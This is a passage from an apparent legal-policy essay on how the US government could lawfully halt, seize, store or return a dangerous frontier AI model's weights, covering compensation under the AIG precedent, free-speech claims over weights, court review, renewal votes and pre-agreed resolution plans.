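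The insurer American International Group (AIG) was days from bankruptcy in September 2008. On a Friday it told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) that it urgently needed $13 billion to $18 billion, and by Monday its estimate had reached $75 billion. On Tuesday the New York Fed offered to lend it up to $85 billion on terms that included a 79.9% stake in the company. All but one of AIG's 12 directors voted to accept. The government eventually made a net return of $22.7 billion on the rescue, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2018), which argued the government's side.

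Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, sued for more than $20 billion on behalf of itself and others, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Starr International Company v. US* (2017). After a 37-day trial, a judge held that the Bank had no authority to demand the shares, but awarded nothing because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless. The appeals court then overturned the finding that the Bank had acted illegally, because the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had chosen not to sue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*.

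An AI developer would have a stronger claim to compensation than the plaintiffs in the AIG case, because it could not refuse a seizure order, whereas AIG's directors could have refused the loan. Officials would also struggle to argue that a company worth $400 billion the day before the seizure would have been worth nothing without it. They might show that thieves were about to steal the model, but that would reduce the value of only that model.

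The rule about who may sue could still block the company's shareholders. If an administrator replaces the board, a government appointee would decide whether the company sues the government. Congress should let someone independent bring the claim, such as the former directors or a court-appointed lawyer.

### Whether weights are protected speech

A developer might also argue that the order violates its freedom of speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights. They rely on a 1990s case in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that stopped him from freely publishing his encryption program. A district court treated the program's source code, which people can read, as speech. On appeal, judges distinguished source code from object code, the version a computer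 runs. Weights look more like object code because they are billions of numbers that hardly anyone can read.

The opposing view is that code can be speech even if it also makes a machine do something. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that object code could have some protection as speech, but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted what the program did. Mark and Scher accept that the law is unsettled, and the Bernstein ruling does not bind other courts. A developer that wanted to publish its weights for researchers would have a better speech argument than one that kept them secret.

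Even if weights are speech, a halt based on the model's ability to attack power grids would have a good chance of surviving in court, since it concerns what the model can do. An order aimed at the political opinions in the model's answers, or a ban on engineers publishing their methods, would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat secrecy rules for AI research as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They think a licensing system for models would face an easier test.

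### Getting the order before a judge

The Constitution does not always require a hearing before a seizure. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let city inspectors seize and destroy poultry they judged rotten without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards and recover its value if the food had been sound. The same reasoning supports seizing model weights before the developer gets a hearing, but it gives less support to destroying them, because the developer might then be unable to prove that the model was safe.

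The U.S. House of Representatives text of the AI Kill Switch Act gives a company 60 days from the emergency order to go to court. A company that took the full 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and then waited five days for an answer would have used a week of that time.

A request to the Secretary does not suspend the order. The bill doesn't specify whether a court challenge does, but appeals courts can normally suspend an order while they review it. They consider the challenger's chance of winning, the harm it would suffer in the meantime and the public interest. If the government claimed that a model could shut down power grids, judges would probably leave the order in place. The bill sets no deadline for their final decision and no expiry date for the order.

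Even a fast court case can take about eight months. In May 2024, TikTok went to the same appeals court to challenge the law that required its Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. It lost in December, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, a week after hearing arguments. Both courts decided without relying on the classified evidence the government had submitted. An AI developer's model could lose most of its commercial value during a wait that long.

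TikTok's case also depended on a published statute. In a dispute over a dangerous model, the main evidence would be test results. The government might refuse to publish them, as it refused to publish the reasons for its June 2026 directive. Perez proposes giving supervisors and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence behind a stop. Judges would need similar access, because they can't properly assess a danger from a summary written by the officials who issued the order.

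Judges can read classified evidence in private and appoint an expert. The expert could rerun the disputed test on the sealed model in an isolated laboratory and report the result without revealing the method of attack. The developer's security-cleared lawyers should be able to question the expert. Judges would still struggle to assess forecasts, such as how soon spies might steal the weights, and courts often defer to officials on such questions.

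It would make sense for court review to be more thorough when the government's intervention does more harm. For a short halt, it may be enough for a judge to check within days whether officials had the authority to act and some credible test evidence. Taking custody of the weights should lead to a fuller hearing within weeks, with an independent expert.

### Four ways for control to end

Officials could return the model on conditions. There is a small precedent in the June 2026 directive, after which Anthropic trained a new filter and restored access in stages. A filter would not be enough for the power-grid model, because anyone with the weights could remove it. The developer might have to pass a security inspection, let outside testers confirm that it had removed the dangerous ability, and accept further tests at set points if training resumed. Officials could instead wait until grid operators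 had fixed the weaknesses the model exploited.

Selling the company would end the government's control of the business without releasing the dangerous model. After paying creditors, officials would give any remaining money to the shareholders, which would reduce what the government owed them. Officials would still have to store or destroy the weights.

Storing the weights permanently would probably cost the government the most. It usually owes full market value for property it takes permanently, but only the value of the property's use for a temporary taking. It would also have to pay for guards. Destroying the weights might cost it little if the danger exception applied. Officials therefore have a financial reason to destroy a model that researchers might still need, so the agency that decides should not have to pay compensation from its own budget.

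### Deadlines and renewal votes

Someone also has to make officials decide how government control will end. Officials had no deadline for deciding what to do with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which were still in conservatorship after 18 years. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day limit on halt orders is better, but the official who issued an order would also decide whether to renew it.

Congress could require its own vote, though the record of emergency powers suggests that it matters whether the vote is to continue government control or to end it. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 required Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency. Congress held no such votes for decades, and presidents renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran year after year. When Congress voted to end an emergency in 2019, President Trump vetoed the resolution. A vote to continue government control would put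 the burden on the people who want to keep it.

If government control expired automatically, a deadlocked Congress could release the power-grid model by accident. The law could avoid this by treating the company and the weights separately. If Congress did not vote within six months, the owners would get their company back, but the weights would stay sealed until a court approved their return, permanent storage or destruction. This would protect the owners from indefinite government control of their business without making a safety decision depend on whether Congress votes in time.

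### What a resolution plan could settle

A resolution plan could settle much of this in advance. The developer and the government could choose an arbitrator, a valuation method and an expert with the necessary security clearance. They could also agree on which tests the model must pass before the government returns it, who may sue on the company's behalf if it loses its board, and which older models must stay online.

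Valuation would be the hardest part to agree on, because developers would want a high price for their weights and officials would want a low one. Congress could require each developer to declare a value for every frontier model, charge a small fee on that value, and cap compensation at the same amount. At a fee of 0.5%, declaring $2 billion would cost $10 million and declaring $200 billion would cost $1 billion. A developer might still sue for more, so the law would have to make accepting the cap a condition of receiving a real benefit, such as a licence. Even then, a court might reject the cap under *Horne*.

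The parties would need to update the plan for each major model, because a test or price agreed a year earlier could be useless. They could not agree in advance how dangerous an unexpected ability would be. But if they had already settled the price and the procedure, a judge who had only a few days could focus on the evidence of danger.
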